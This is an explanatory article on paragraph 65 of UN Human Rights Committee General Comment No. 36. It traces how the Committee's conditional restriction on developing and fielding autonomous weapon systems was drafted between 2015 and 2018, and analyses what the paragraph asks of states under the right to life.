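# General Comment No. 36 of the UN Human Rights Committee on autonomous weapons and the right to life

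## The Committee, the right to life and the source of the passage

General Comment No. 36 is the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. The Committee adopted the comment in October 2018. Most of its seventy paragraphs cover subjects other than weapons, such as the death penalty, policing and abortion. In paragraph 65, the Committee discusses weapons and uses autonomous weapon systems as its example. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

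In a three-sentence paragraph of the final text of *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to consider how weapons affect the right to life. A state that deploys, uses, sells or buys existing weapons, or that studies, develops, acquires or adopts weapons or ways of waging war, must always consider "their impact on the right to life". As an example, the Committee writes that developing autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises hard legal and ethical questions, including the question of legal responsibility for their use. It concludes that such systems "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other relevant rules of international law.

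The Committee's wording allows a state to develop and field an autonomous weapon once someone has established that its use would be lawful. The next paragraph, on weapons of mass destruction, is much closer to a prohibition. The Committee calls the threat or use of such weapons "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and tells states to refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring, stockpiling, selling, transferring and using them. It ties those duties to states' existing international obligations, but includes no similar exception for lawful use.

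The Committee gave two sources for paragraph 65, both in endnotes. It cited Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions for the opening duty. This 1977 rule requires a weapons review, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. The list "study, development, acquisition or adoption" comes from that article. The Committee cited paragraphs 113 and 114 of a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, for the conclusion about autonomous weapons. It cited none of its own decisions or findings on particular states for paragraph 65, though it often does so in the endnotes elsewhere in No. 36.

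The key phrase has "judgement" in the advance unedited version, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36 (2018) on article 6* (2018), dated 30 October 2018, and "judgment" in the official edition of September 2019. The wording of paragraph 65 is otherwise the same in both, as are the two citations.

### The Covenant and the Committee

The first paragraph of Article 6 of the Covenant gives every human being "the inherent right to life", requires the law to protect that right and forbids arbitrary killing. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (LCNP) quotes it in a commentary on General Comment No. 36. The rest of Article 6 mostly limits the death penalty, and no part of it mentions weapons. States may suspend some Covenant rights in an emergency, but they may not suspend the right to life, even during armed conflict.

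The right is not absolute, because Article 6 protects people from being "arbitrarily" deprived of life. A killing can comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary. The Committee reads the term as covering injustice, inappropriateness and unpredictability, along with failures of due process, reasonableness, necessity and proportionality. For instance, police may not use lethal force to stop an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone. In armed conflict, international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities, also applies, and force that complies with it is "in general, not arbitrary". The Committee adds that a state can violate Article 6 by exposing people to foreseeable threats even if nobody dies, so a weapon can raise a right-to-life question before anyone fires it.

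The Committee consists of eighteen independent experts and monitors how states carry out the Covenant. It examines reports from states, publishes its findings on each as concluding observations, and decides complaints from individuals. It is separate from the Human Rights Council, which is a body of states. Both are part of the history of paragraph 65, because Heyns wrote the 2013 report for the Council and the Committee later cited it.

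A general comment sets out how the Committee interprets an article of the Covenant. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018), then-Chair Yuji Iwasawa said the purpose was to codify the interpretation the Committee had already expressed through its jurisprudence, and warned members against setting new standards. In the UN press release, which appears in IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment on the ‘right to life’* (2018), Yuval Shany, who chaired the Committee when No. 36 came out, called the comment a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations, though states may not give it that much authority.

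No. 36 replaced two shorter comments on the same article, No. 6 of 1982 and No. 14 of 1984. LCNP puts the 1982 comment at a page and a half, while No. 36 fills fifteen pages before the endnotes. The Committee had already written about war and weapons in the earlier comments. The 1984 comment dealt with nuclear weapons, and the Committee cited it in 2018 for the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. It cited the 1982 comment for the idea that preventing war is among the most important safeguards of the right to life. The subject had widened by 2018, however, and Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) lists the development and sale of weapons among the developments that No. 36 addressed.

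### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Committee did not define autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 65. The usual definition is in the report it cited, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, where Heyns (2013) used "lethal autonomous robotics" for robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The US Department of Defense used the same definition, and so did Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) kept the substance of the definition but changed the term to "autonomous weapons".

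In the 2013 report, Heyns treated autonomy as a matter of degree. With a remotely piloted drone, a person is "in the loop" and decides whether to fire. With a fully autonomous weapon, people set the goals and switch the system on but are "out of the loop", because the machine picks the targets. In between, a supervisor "on the loop" watches the weapon and can override it. Heyns doubted that this safeguard would always be effective. A machine may act within nanoseconds on information that the supervisor cannot access, so a supervised weapon could in practice be autonomous.

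Heyns also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured, predictable setting. An autonomous system can operate in an open and changing setting, so its behaviour may be unpredictable, especially when it encounters other autonomous systems. He warned that the word "autonomous" could mislead people into thinking these systems have free will or moral agency.

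According to Heyns, no state had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy by 2013, but several weapons were partly autonomous. The US Phalanx system automatically detected, tracked and engaged anti-ship missiles. Israel's Harpy was designed to find and destroy radar emitters after launch without further instructions. Samsung Techwin's guard robots in the Korean demilitarized zone detected targets by infrared. People operated them, but they also had an "automatic mode".

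### What Heyns recommended in 2013

Heyns wrote the report as the Council's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on unlawful killing. He took up the topic from his predecessor, Philip Alston, who had asked in 2010 for an expert group on robotic weapons and the law. Heyns presented the new report in Geneva on 29 May 2013. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics*, governments gave their views on fully autonomous weapons in the debate that followed, for the first time in any multilateral forum.

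Heyns described the report as "a call for pause". He thought a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy humanitarian law, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He also saw possible benefits, since robots do not act out of panic or revenge. But he doubted that machines had the judgement and compassion that decisions about killing may require, and he left open whether letting machines make those decisions is wrong in itself, however well they perform.

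The Committee cited two of Heyns's recommendations in its 2017 draft and again in the final text. In paragraph 113 he asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium on lethal autonomous robotics, to last until states had agreed on an international framework. Each moratorium would cover at least making and testing the weapons, acquiring or transferring them, and deploying or using them. In paragraph 114 he asked the Council to invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel with members from law, robotics, computer science, the military, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel would have a year to take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework.

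Heyns also made recommendations directly to states. He urged them to commit to following humanitarian and human rights law in everything they did with robotic weapons, and to adopt rigorous procedures to ensure compliance at each stage of development. He wanted them to be more open about their weapons reviews. These reviews are internal, and states have no duty to disclose the results, so he asked governments to reveal at least the procedure they followed. He recommended that developers write codes of conduct.

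*Christof at the UN*, by Aptel, Probert and colleagues, recounts that the UN took up autonomous weapons mainly as a disarmament issue, in Geneva meetings under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The panel proposal did not determine this course. Heyns took part in the meetings and made human rights arguments there.

### From moratorium to condition

The Committee's sentence is much milder than the recommendations cited in its endnote. Under Heyns's paragraph 113, every state would hold back until governments had agreed on a framework, regardless of what it could show about its own weapon. Under paragraph 65 of the General Comment, a state can proceed without such an agreement if use of the weapon is found to conform with the law. The Committee did not say who makes that finding, and it did not ask for a panel or a new treaty.

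The Committee went further than Heyns on one point by naming development. His list of activities includes testing and production but not development, and in the same report he observed that the value people place on free scientific inquiry is a powerful reason not to regulate research and development. He went further in public when he presented the report, calling for a global pause in "development and deployment", according to CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*. The Committee joined development to "put into operation" with "and", so it is arguable whether the passage covers a state that develops such a weapon but never fields it.

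Paragraph 109 of Heyns's report, in the conclusions, is a closer match for paragraph 65, though the Committee did not cite it. There Heyns put the burden of proof on those who wish to deploy the weapons. They would have to demonstrate that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances, and the proof required would be "considerable". The Committee's "unless" follows nearly the same logic, ruling out use until someone has shown that it is acceptable. Heyns was stricter about the standard of proof and about tying it to specific uses, and paragraph 65 includes neither detail.

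People who know the text well still call paragraph 65 a moratorium. Aptel and colleagues, one of whom is Shany, write that the Committee called for a moratorium on the use of autonomous weapons until their compatibility with the right to life "is fully established". The word does not appear in the paragraph, but Heyns had also used it loosely. A 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense barred the development and fielding of such weapons unless officials followed certain procedures, and Heyns praised it as imposing "a form of moratorium". Paragraph 65 is a moratorium if the word can mean a bar that lifts when a condition is met. It differs from the moratorium in paragraph 113, which no state could lift by proving something about its own weapon.

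### Heyns's offices and the two rapporteurs

No. 36 had two rapporteurs, Yuval Shany and Sir Nigel Rodley. A Committee rapporteur is a member who prepares a draft and leads the discussion of it. Aptel and colleagues name both men, as does UN Geneva (2018) in its summary of the meeting at which the Committee adopted the text. Some descriptions of No. 36 wrongly call Heyns a co-rapporteur, because the Committee drew on his report and he later sat on the Committee. The editor's note to *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security* (Goodman, Heyns and Shany), an interview with Heyns and Shany about No. 36, identifies Shany as the rapporteur and Heyns only as a member.

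Heyns was special rapporteur from 1 August 2010 to 31 July 2016, according to his last report to the UN General Assembly, so he was still outside the Committee when it opened work on No. 36 with a half-day discussion in July 2015. Aptel and colleagues report that during his final months as rapporteur he talked informally with Rodley and Shany about the draft, and drew their attention to new standards on investigating suspicious deaths and to a general comment on the right to life by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

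Heyns joined the Committee in 2017, served one term and chose not to stand for a second. He took part in the second reading of the draft, which began in October 2017. Aptel and colleagues describe him as "heavily involved" in drafting the paragraph on autonomous weapons, which rested partly on his own earlier report.

The similar titles probably cause some of the confusion, and the next general comment may add to it. Heyns was rapporteur for No. 37, on peaceful assembly, according to the Omega Research Foundation's *Remembering Christof Heyns*. In the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program's *In Memoriam Christof Heyns*, the law professor Gerald Neuman calls him the main author of No. 37.

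Rodley was the one who pushed for a new comment on the right to life. He died before the Committee finished it, and Shany continued alone. By October 2018 Shany was also the Committee's Chair, and he presented the final version in both roles. According to UN Geneva, before adopting it the members watched a clip from their 116th session in which Rodley explained why they should write it.

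## How the wording was argued out, 2015 to 2018

The Committee took more than three years to write General Comment No. 36. The work opened with a public discussion on 14 July 2015. The Committee received 115 written submissions for that discussion from civil society groups, academics and national human rights institutions, according to CGLJ Resource Hub's *Human Rights Committee Developing New Right to Life General Comment* (2015). Members then went through the rapporteurs' draft twice, paragraph by paragraph. They finished the first reading in July 2017, invited written comments, and began the second reading that October.

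Progress was slow because members argued over single words. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3222nd meeting* (2015) covers an hour and forty minutes in which they settled four short introductory paragraphs, and one member asked how "informed" differed from "infused". The Committee also adopts general comments by consensus, so members had to be flexible, as Shany reminded them during an argument about nuclear weapons in July 2016 (UN Human Rights Committee, *Summary record of the 3288th meeting*, 2016).

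### The first reading

The members discussed new weapons, "such as killer robots", in June 2016 (UN Geneva 2016). By 7 July the draft already included the phrase "lacking in human compassion and judgment", according to UN Geneva's press summary of that day's meeting, *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*. Heyns was not yet on the Committee, so he did not propose the phrase as a member, but his 2013 report and his informal talks with the rapporteurs may have influenced it.

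On 12 July Shany told the members that the last sentence, which restricted use, had caused a great deal of discussion without consensus. The rapporteurs had therefore put it in square brackets, which UN drafters use for words still in dispute. The Committee provisionally adopted the paragraph in that form.

Shany also pointed out a new reference to peacetime. It seemed fitting, he said in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), because a robot in Dallas had delivered the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five police officers. However, the Dallas attack took place on the evening of 7 July, and UN Geneva's summary of that morning's meeting already describes the paragraph as covering both war and peace. Dallas therefore probably illustrated the new reference rather than prompted it, and the example was imperfect because the police operated the robot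 by remote control.

The paragraph's number changed from 14 in the press summary of 7 July 2016 to 13 in the official record of 12 July, and then to 12 in the draft that the Committee adopted on first reading a year later.

The July 2017 draft of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36 on article 6* called the weapons "new lethal autonomous robotics" and used their development "for use in military operations" as its example. In the bracketed last sentence, the Committee advised against putting them into operation "unless and until a normative framework has been established" to ensure that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant law. The words "developed and" were bracketed separately within that sentence. The members therefore still had to decide whether to keep the sentence and, if so, whether it should cover development.

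Under the framework condition, even a state that could prove its own weapon was lawful would still have had to wait for someone to establish the rules. The Committee did not say that the framework had to be an international agreement, but the draft was otherwise close to the moratorium that Heyns had recommended in 2013.

### What governments and campaigners wanted

The second reading of the paragraph began on 3 April 2018. Shany opened by summarising the many outside comments. Some states thought new weapons were a matter for international humanitarian law and so not for the Committee. Shany answered that the Committee was dealing with weapons because of their effect on the right to life. Some submissions proposed deleting everything in brackets, and others only the words "developed and". The Chair, Yuji Iwasawa, added later in the meeting that a number of states had recommended deleting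 the last sentence.

Shany attributed the objections on autonomous weapons only to "some States", so it is unclear whether they came from countries that were developing such weapons. Earlier that morning, he had named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United Kingdom when discussing their proposals on private security companies.

Another suggestion, which influenced the final text more than any other comment, was that the Committee should avoid implying that no normative framework existed yet. A government that considers existing humanitarian law sufficient could hardly accept being told to wait for a framework.

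Campaigners wanted a stronger paragraph. In *The Right to Life* (2017), its submission on the draft, Amnesty International objected to the term "lethal autonomous robotics" because it left out weapons designed to injure or subdue people, and preferred "fully autonomous weapons systems". It also wanted the Committee to mention policing, since the draft's example was purely military.

Amnesty mainly asked the Committee to say that states should prohibit weapons that select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. It doubted that a machine could assess a complicated policing situation well enough to follow the rule that officers may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It also argued that a robot could not tell a legal function from an illegal one, which it thought would undermine accountability.

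Amnesty had a useful precedent in a joint report of February 2016 on the policing of assemblies, in which two special rapporteurs recommended a prohibition. One was Heyns, who then held the mandate on extrajudicial executions. Two years later he argued in the Committee for something milder.

Shany turned the request down. In line with the discussion at first reading, he did not believe that autonomous weapons were by definition less compatible with the right to life than weapons operated by humans.

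One member, Duncan Muhumuza, was uneasy about how much anonymous contributors could ask for. Shany replied that some organisations had to keep their identities confidential, and that Committee members could see who they were.

### Keeping or deleting the last sentence

The debate on 3 April lasted an hour, and eleven members spoke. By the end of it they had changed most of the last sentence. Its main versions were these:

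| Version | Weapons | What states are told not to do | Exception | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of July 2017 | lethal autonomous robotics | "should not be [developed and] put into operation" | "unless and until a normative framework has been established" | "relevant norms" |
| Shany's opening proposal | fully autonomous weapons systems | "should not be put into operation" | "unless pursuant to a normative framework" | "existing norms" |
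| Cleveland's proposal | autonomous weapons systems | "must not be put into operation" | "until it is established" | "relevant norms" |
| Shany's closing redraft | autonomous weapons systems | "should not be developed or put into operation" | "unless it has been established" | "relevant norms" |
| Final text | autonomous weapon systems | "should not be developed and put into operation" | "unless it has been established" | "relevant norms" |

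Olivier de Frouville wanted to delete the sentence. He said the Committee had no experience of the subject and other bodies were already discussing it. He would have stopped after the second sentence, which says that the weapons raise difficult legal and ethical questions. He hoped the Committee would return to the matter when it knew more. Iwasawa was also reluctant to keep the sentence, because the Committee had no jurisprudence on autonomous weapons to codify.

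Heyns replied that stopping there would leave the issue unresolved, and that the Committee had to do more than list its concerns if it wanted to offer guidance. He also denied that the sentence created a new standard, saying it only reaffirmed that any use of these weapons must comply with international law. Mauro Politi and Ilze Brands Kehris agreed that the sentence should stay, though both wanted cautious wording. Photini Pazartzis was less committed and discussed what wording to use "if" the Committee kept the sentence.

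Heyns wanted a position between a ban and silence. He said that individual members might well favour a complete ban, but that there was no general consensus for one. Under a consensus rule, the middle position was probably the most he could get. He also wanted the general comment to remain relevant for ten or twenty years, which was a reason to address weapons that were only beginning to appear. The sentence on these weapons has so little detail because supporters could defend it as a restatement of existing law only if it added almost nothing to that law.

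Yadh Ben Achour doubted that the Committee was being consistent. He observed that it sometimes gave itself the right to set new rules without any jurisprudence, and at other times declined to do so because it was not a legislature. He also saw a contradiction between the rules on warfare, which allow states to improve their defences and develop more advanced weapons, and human rights law, which now called for them to limit that development. He thought the Committee had to face this contradiction but proposed no wording to resolve it.

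### From a framework to a finding

Shany's opening proposal kept the reference to a framework but removed the demand for a new one. He proposed that States should not use the weapons "unless pursuant to a normative framework" that clearly provided for lawful use. Heyns liked this wording because it was neutral on whether the existing framework was adequate.

Sarah Cleveland thought that readers could still take Shany's version to mean that no adequate law existed. She proposed leaving out the mention of a framework and saying that states must not put the weapons into operation "until it is established" that using them would comply with Article 6 and any other relevant norms. Politi preferred Shany's version because he thought Cleveland's wording implied that a legal framework establishing conformity would soon be in place. Brands Kehris also considered Shany's version prudent enough.

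Shany nevertheless took up Cleveland's proposal, changing "until" to "unless". This largely dealt with Politi's objection, because "until" suggests that the proof will eventually come and "unless" does not.

The most important change made that day was the removal of the framework. The 2017 draft required a set of rules to be established, while the final text requires it to be established that the weapon's use conforms with the law. The Committee thereby avoided saying that existing law was inadequate, as some submissions had asked, but it also dropped the part of the draft that would have made states wait for new rules.

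The same argument recurred on a smaller scale over whether to refer to "existing" or "relevant" norms. The 2017 draft had "relevant", and Shany proposed "existing". When Heyns asked why, Cleveland explained that she had used "relevant" to leave room for new norms to develop. Heyns agreed with her and Shany gave way. Under this wording, a weapon will also have to comply with any future treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas a government could have argued that "existing" covered only the law as it stood in 2018.

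### Development, "must" and "should"

Shany wanted to leave out the word "development" because he thought it more prudent for the Committee to address only the point at which states put weapons into operation. Ahmed Fathalla disagreed, pointing to a trend towards restricting development in reviews of existing treaties, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. He argued that the Committee should encourage that trend, particularly as new weapons were even more likely than existing ones to threaten the right to life. Heyns also wanted to keep the word. He thought it was acceptable because the exception for lawful use would apply to development as well.

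The choice between "should not" and "must not" became tied to whether the text would cover development. The draft used "should not", while Cleveland's wording used "must not" and left development out. Shany told the members that if they chose "must", they would have to drop development. Cleveland answered that "must" was stronger and covered development by implication, since a state could not field a weapon until someone had established that it was lawful. Her argument works only for weapons that a state intends to field. Under her wording, a government could still build and test a weapon and leave the legal question until later.

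In his closing redraft Shany kept development and "should". The members had in effect accepted a weaker verb in return for a wider subject.

He also wrote "developed *or* put into operation", which would have covered each activity separately. In the final text the Committee went back to the "and" of the 2017 draft, which again left open whether development alone was covered.

### "Fully autonomous" or "autonomous"

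Following requests such as Amnesty's, Shany proposed replacing "lethal autonomous robotics" with "fully autonomous weapons systems". Politi agreed, but de Frouville wanted to go back to the less specific term in the draft. He argued that a fully autonomous weapon, operating without any significant human intervention and with incalculable consequences, would be incompatible with Article 6 in any case, so it made little sense to set conditions for its use that it could never meet.

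Cleveland took up his point. Including "fully" might suggest that such systems could one day be acceptable, so she proposed "autonomous weapons systems". Fathalla and Brands Kehris supported deleting the word. Heyns would have preferred to keep it but did not insist, since the last sentence would require every weapon to comply with international law anyway.

Shany accepted the deletion for a different reason. He expected hybrid systems, part human and part machine, in the near future and wanted the wording to cover a wider range of systems. He also argued that machines lack some human failings as well as human virtues, which in his view complicated the case for a ban.

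The wider term makes it harder for a state to avoid the paragraph by giving a human supervisor a minor role. Dropping "lethal" also brought in weapons designed to injure or subdue, as Amnesty had asked. But de Frouville's view that full autonomy is unlawful in itself does not appear in the text. UN Geneva's press summary, *Human Rights Committee Continues Discussion on Draft General Comment*, attributes to "some" members the opinion that fully autonomous weapons would be "absolutely incompatible" with the right to life. In the official record, only de Frouville argues this as his own view, and he used the argument to support a more cautious paragraph.

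Nobody proposed changing "lacking in human compassion and judgement".

### Sale, purchase and policing

The members struggled with the paragraph's first sentence, on considering a weapon's impact on the right to life, although its content was mild. In the 2017 draft it covered states that used existing weapons and states that studied, developed, acquired or adopted new ones, but it did not mention sellers. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, had proposed adding the sale of arms, and Fathalla supported the idea. He argued that if the Committee addressed those who acquired weapons, it should address those who sold them. He was also worried about illegal trade, through which many weapons reach armed groups outside state control.

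Shany had meanwhile proposed that states should consider the impact "prior to deployment". He told the members that they could not have both additions, because a seller no longer controls when or how the buyer deploys a weapon. Fathalla objected that deployment was too late, because the Committee was asking states to think about the right to life while they were still developing a weapon. Pazartzis agreed. Heyns pointed out that the rule on weapons reviews in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already applied from the study of a weapon onwards, and suggested that the Committee follow it. The Committee dropped the phrase "prior to deployment".

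While the members were debating that phrase, Cleveland suggested putting "sale" next to "use". She said that states selling weapons should take into account what a buyer might do with them. Politi noticed that this placement would cover only existing weapons and wanted "sale" listed among the activities concerning new ones. Fathalla asked for "purchase" as well, in case readers took "acquisition" to mean development alone.

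In the redraft, Shany listed "deployment, use, sale or purchase" together under existing weapons. As a result, countries that will never build an autonomous weapon still have to consider the right to life when they buy one, and exporters have to consider it even if their own forces never use what they sell.

Heyns was also concerned that the first sentence gave the impression that the paragraph was only about warfare, and he wanted the Committee to make clear that it applied to policing too. Shany did not adopt this suggestion, saying that the words "in times of peace" in the last sentence already covered law enforcement. The Committee did eventually remove "for use in military operations" from the example, a limitation that Amnesty had criticised.

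### Adoption

Iwasawa asked Shany to prepare a clean version, and the members adopted it, as amended, at the start of their next meeting on the general comment, on 5 April 2018. According to UN Geneva's press summary of that meeting, *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*, Iwasawa was still urging his colleagues to keep to what the law was, not what it should be, and to avoid creating new obligations for states. The sentence he had been reluctant to keep remained in the text.

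The second reading continued until the autumn. The Committee moved the weapons paragraph from the introduction to the last part of the general comment, which deals with how Article 6 relates to other rights and bodies of law. It became paragraph 65. In the records of October 2018, though, "paragraph 65" still means the paragraph on the environment, which became paragraph 62 in the final text. When UN Geneva (2018) reported that some states had accused the Committee of adding new obligations in its discussion of paragraph 65, the complaint was about environmental law.

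The Committee adopted the whole general comment by consensus on 30 October 2018. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3561st meeting* (2018) shows that Fathalla, as Vice-Chair, presided over the first part of the meeting and that Shany, by then the Chair, took over later. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts General Comment on the Right to Life* (2018) reports that Shany, when presenting the final version, said the Committee should complete its general comments somewhat faster, in about two years.

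## What the paragraph asks of states

The Committee makes two demands of states in paragraph 65 and words the first more strongly. States "must always consider" a weapon's effect on the right to life, but they "should not" develop and field autonomous weapons unless their use has been found to be lawful.

In Goodman and colleagues, Heyns and Shany explain that the Committee deliberately used "must" and "shall" for standards it regarded as binding, and "should" for soft law, which guides states without binding them. They acknowledge grey areas, because soft law can become customary law over time. On this account, the Committee regarded the duty to consider as binding, while the condition on autonomous weapons is closer to strong advice.

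The Committee's choice of "should" rather than "must" matters less once a weapon is in use, because Article 6 itself forbids arbitrary killing. A state that fields an autonomous weapon without first establishing that its use complies with Article 6 goes against the Committee's advice, and if the weapon then kills someone arbitrarily, the state also breaks the treaty.

The duty to consider applies to conventional as well as autonomous weapons, but the Committee did not say how a state should carry it out, whether it should keep a record, or what it should do if the answer is unfavourable. The Committee was far more specific about Tasers and rubber bullets in paragraph 14, where it called for strict independent testing, monitoring of their effect on the right to life, and use only by trained officers. It was probably more specific there because it had already raised Tasers with the United States,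 whereas it had no findings on autonomous weapons to draw on.

### Weapons reviews and the United States

The closest existing duty is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to "determine" whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances" (quoted in Shany 2024, *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*).

| | Duty to consider | Condition on autonomous weapons | Weapons review |
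|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | Parties to the Covenant | Parties to the Covenant | Parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Weapons | All, existing and new | Autonomous weapon systems | New weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Law to check | The right to life | Article 6 and other relevant international law | The Protocol and any other international law that applies to the state |
| Policing | Covered | Covered | Not covered if the weapon is only for police |
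| What the state does | "must always consider" | "should not" proceed without a finding of conformity | Must "determine" whether use would be unlawful |

Much of this overlaps for a state that has joined both treaties. A weapons review also has to cover other law, including the Covenant, so a thorough review would already test a new weapon against Article 6. The Committee adds sales, weapons a state already owns, and weapons for the police.

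The Article 36 weapons review is stricter in one respect than the duty to consider a weapon's effect on the right to life, because the state has to reach a conclusion. For autonomous weapons, paragraph 65 also calls for a conclusion, though only with a "should". A reviewer under Article 36 checks whether a weapon is prohibited, whereas under paragraph 65 a state in doubt should hold back until it has established that using the weapon would be lawful.

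The United States has joined the Covenant but not the Protocol, so Article 36 does not oblige it to review its weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was the department's own policy, which it could change. The Committee reads the Covenant as giving the United States a duty under international law to consider the right to life whenever it develops, buys or sells a weapon. This is a modest addition, because the binding part does not require the United States to reach any particular conclusion.

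### Arbitrary killing in peace and war

To establish that a weapon conforms with Article 6, a state has to show that using the weapon would not kill people arbitrarily. The test depends on whether there is an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, officers may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat.

Under paragraph 64, breaches of international humanitarian law that endanger civilians in armed conflict, such as indiscriminate attacks, also violate Article 6. Force that complies with humanitarian law is "in general" not arbitrary, but there can be exceptions. Shany confirmed this on 24 October 2018, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018).

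Goodman asked for examples of the exceptions and suggested a duty to capture a suspected fighter when killing is clearly unnecessary. Heyns and Shany replied that the wording allows this reading but does not require it. They added that a killing may also be arbitrary because the state failed to investigate it or had no right to resort to force.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty ban, equates arbitrary killing in war with killing that humanitarian law forbids. This is a narrower reading of Article 6 in wartime than the rapporteur's. If it is right, an army that proves it complies with humanitarian law has also proved that it complies with Article 6, whereas the Committee's reading may require it to prove a little more.

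### The same gun at a border and in battle

Suppose a state mounts a machine gun on a tower and connects it to a heat sensor and a camera. Once an operator switches the system on, the gun fires at any human shape that crosses a marked line.

Police first install the gun on a border in peacetime. Someone who crosses at night may be breaking immigration law, but crossing does not in itself threaten anyone's life. The gun's sensors detect only that a person is there, so it fails the test of necessity.

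The gun also fails the test of last resort, because it can only shoot. Human Rights Watch draws here on the UN's 1990 principles on police use of force, under which officers should try non-violent means first and train in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. Proportionality in policing means using no more force than the threat requires, and here no threat justifies a shot.

The police might improve the gun so that it fires only when the camera detects someone aiming a weapon. Human Rights Watch doubts that software could judge such situations well, because it may misread a face or a tone of voice. A frightened person may also not know how to behave in front of a machine, which could mistake fear for a threat. Whether software would do worse than a nervous border guard is an empirical question. But even an excellent detector would mainly help meet the requirement of necessity. The state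 would still have to show that the system exhausts other options and stops firing when the danger has passed.

Average accuracy would not be enough either, because the Committee regards any killing based on discrimination, "in law or in fact", as arbitrary. Human Rights Watch cites research on three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20 percent in one system and 34 percent in the other two. These figures suggest that a state should test for errors group by group, though they do not predict how a weapon would perform, because guessing gender is a different task from detecting a threat.

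If an army uses the original gun in battle, a person crossing the line may be a lawful target, because soldiers may generally shoot enemy fighters without waiting for an imminent threat. Humanitarian law instead requires the army to distinguish fighters from civilians and take precautions to spare civilians. Proportionality also has a different meaning under this law, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

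A heat sensor cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or an attacker from someone who is wounded or surrendering. Heyns thought the second distinction would be difficult for robots generally. The gun would be unlawful in a town. The army would have a better case if it used the gun for a short period on an isolated front with no civilians and had an operator ready to switch it off, but it would still need a way to spare the wounded and those surrendering.

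Even that case is open to dispute. Shany reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit where, when and against what they use the rest. The ICRC proposed these as new rules and did not claim that existing law bans such weapons, but it said it was hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them against people would carry no significant risk of violations.

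Because the result depends on the setting, a state cannot approve the gun once for every purpose. This fits the Committee's wording, which requires the "use" of a weapon to conform. If the army passes the gun to the police, the state needs a new finding, and Heyns warned in 2013 that military technology moves easily into civilian life. The Committee holds soldiers on law enforcement missions to the rules for police, so an army unit guarding a peaceful border would need the same finding as the border police.

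### Who has to establish conformity

The Committee did not say who must show that a weapon conforms, to whom, or with what proof. The state that wants the weapon is the most natural candidate. Shany writes that the wording "appears to be influenced" by the review process in Article 36. The obvious weakness is that a government would be judging its own case, usually in private.

Shany suggests that the Committee could use its reviews of states' reports to monitor how governments develop and use military AI. But these reviews are periodic, and the Committee claimed no power to approve weapons in advance, so it is better placed to question a state's finding about a weapon afterwards than to make its own.

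Shany suggests that autonomous weapons might be shown to conform with Article 6 once there is enough data on how well they comply with the law. He also expects transparency, supervision beforehand, control during operation and accountability afterwards. He would compare the machine with real soldiers, who make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes, rather than with an ideal human. That is a fair way to judge whether a weapon would improve matters, but it does not settle conformity with Article 6, because a lower rate of unlawful killing does not make the remaining killings lawful.

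Gathering such data also requires building and testing the weapon. If the condition barred all development until the state had proof, no state could ever produce that proof. A workable reading is that the state checks at each stage, as in a weapons review, and stops if it finds a problem it cannot fix.

### Responsibility and investigation

State responsibility is the easier part of the legal question the Committee raised, because the Covenant binds states. A state that uses a machine to kill remains answerable for the death. Under paragraph 15, a state remains responsible even when it authorises private contractors to use force.

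Individuals are harder to hold responsible. The candidates Heyns listed were programmers, manufacturers and sellers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for that rule to work.

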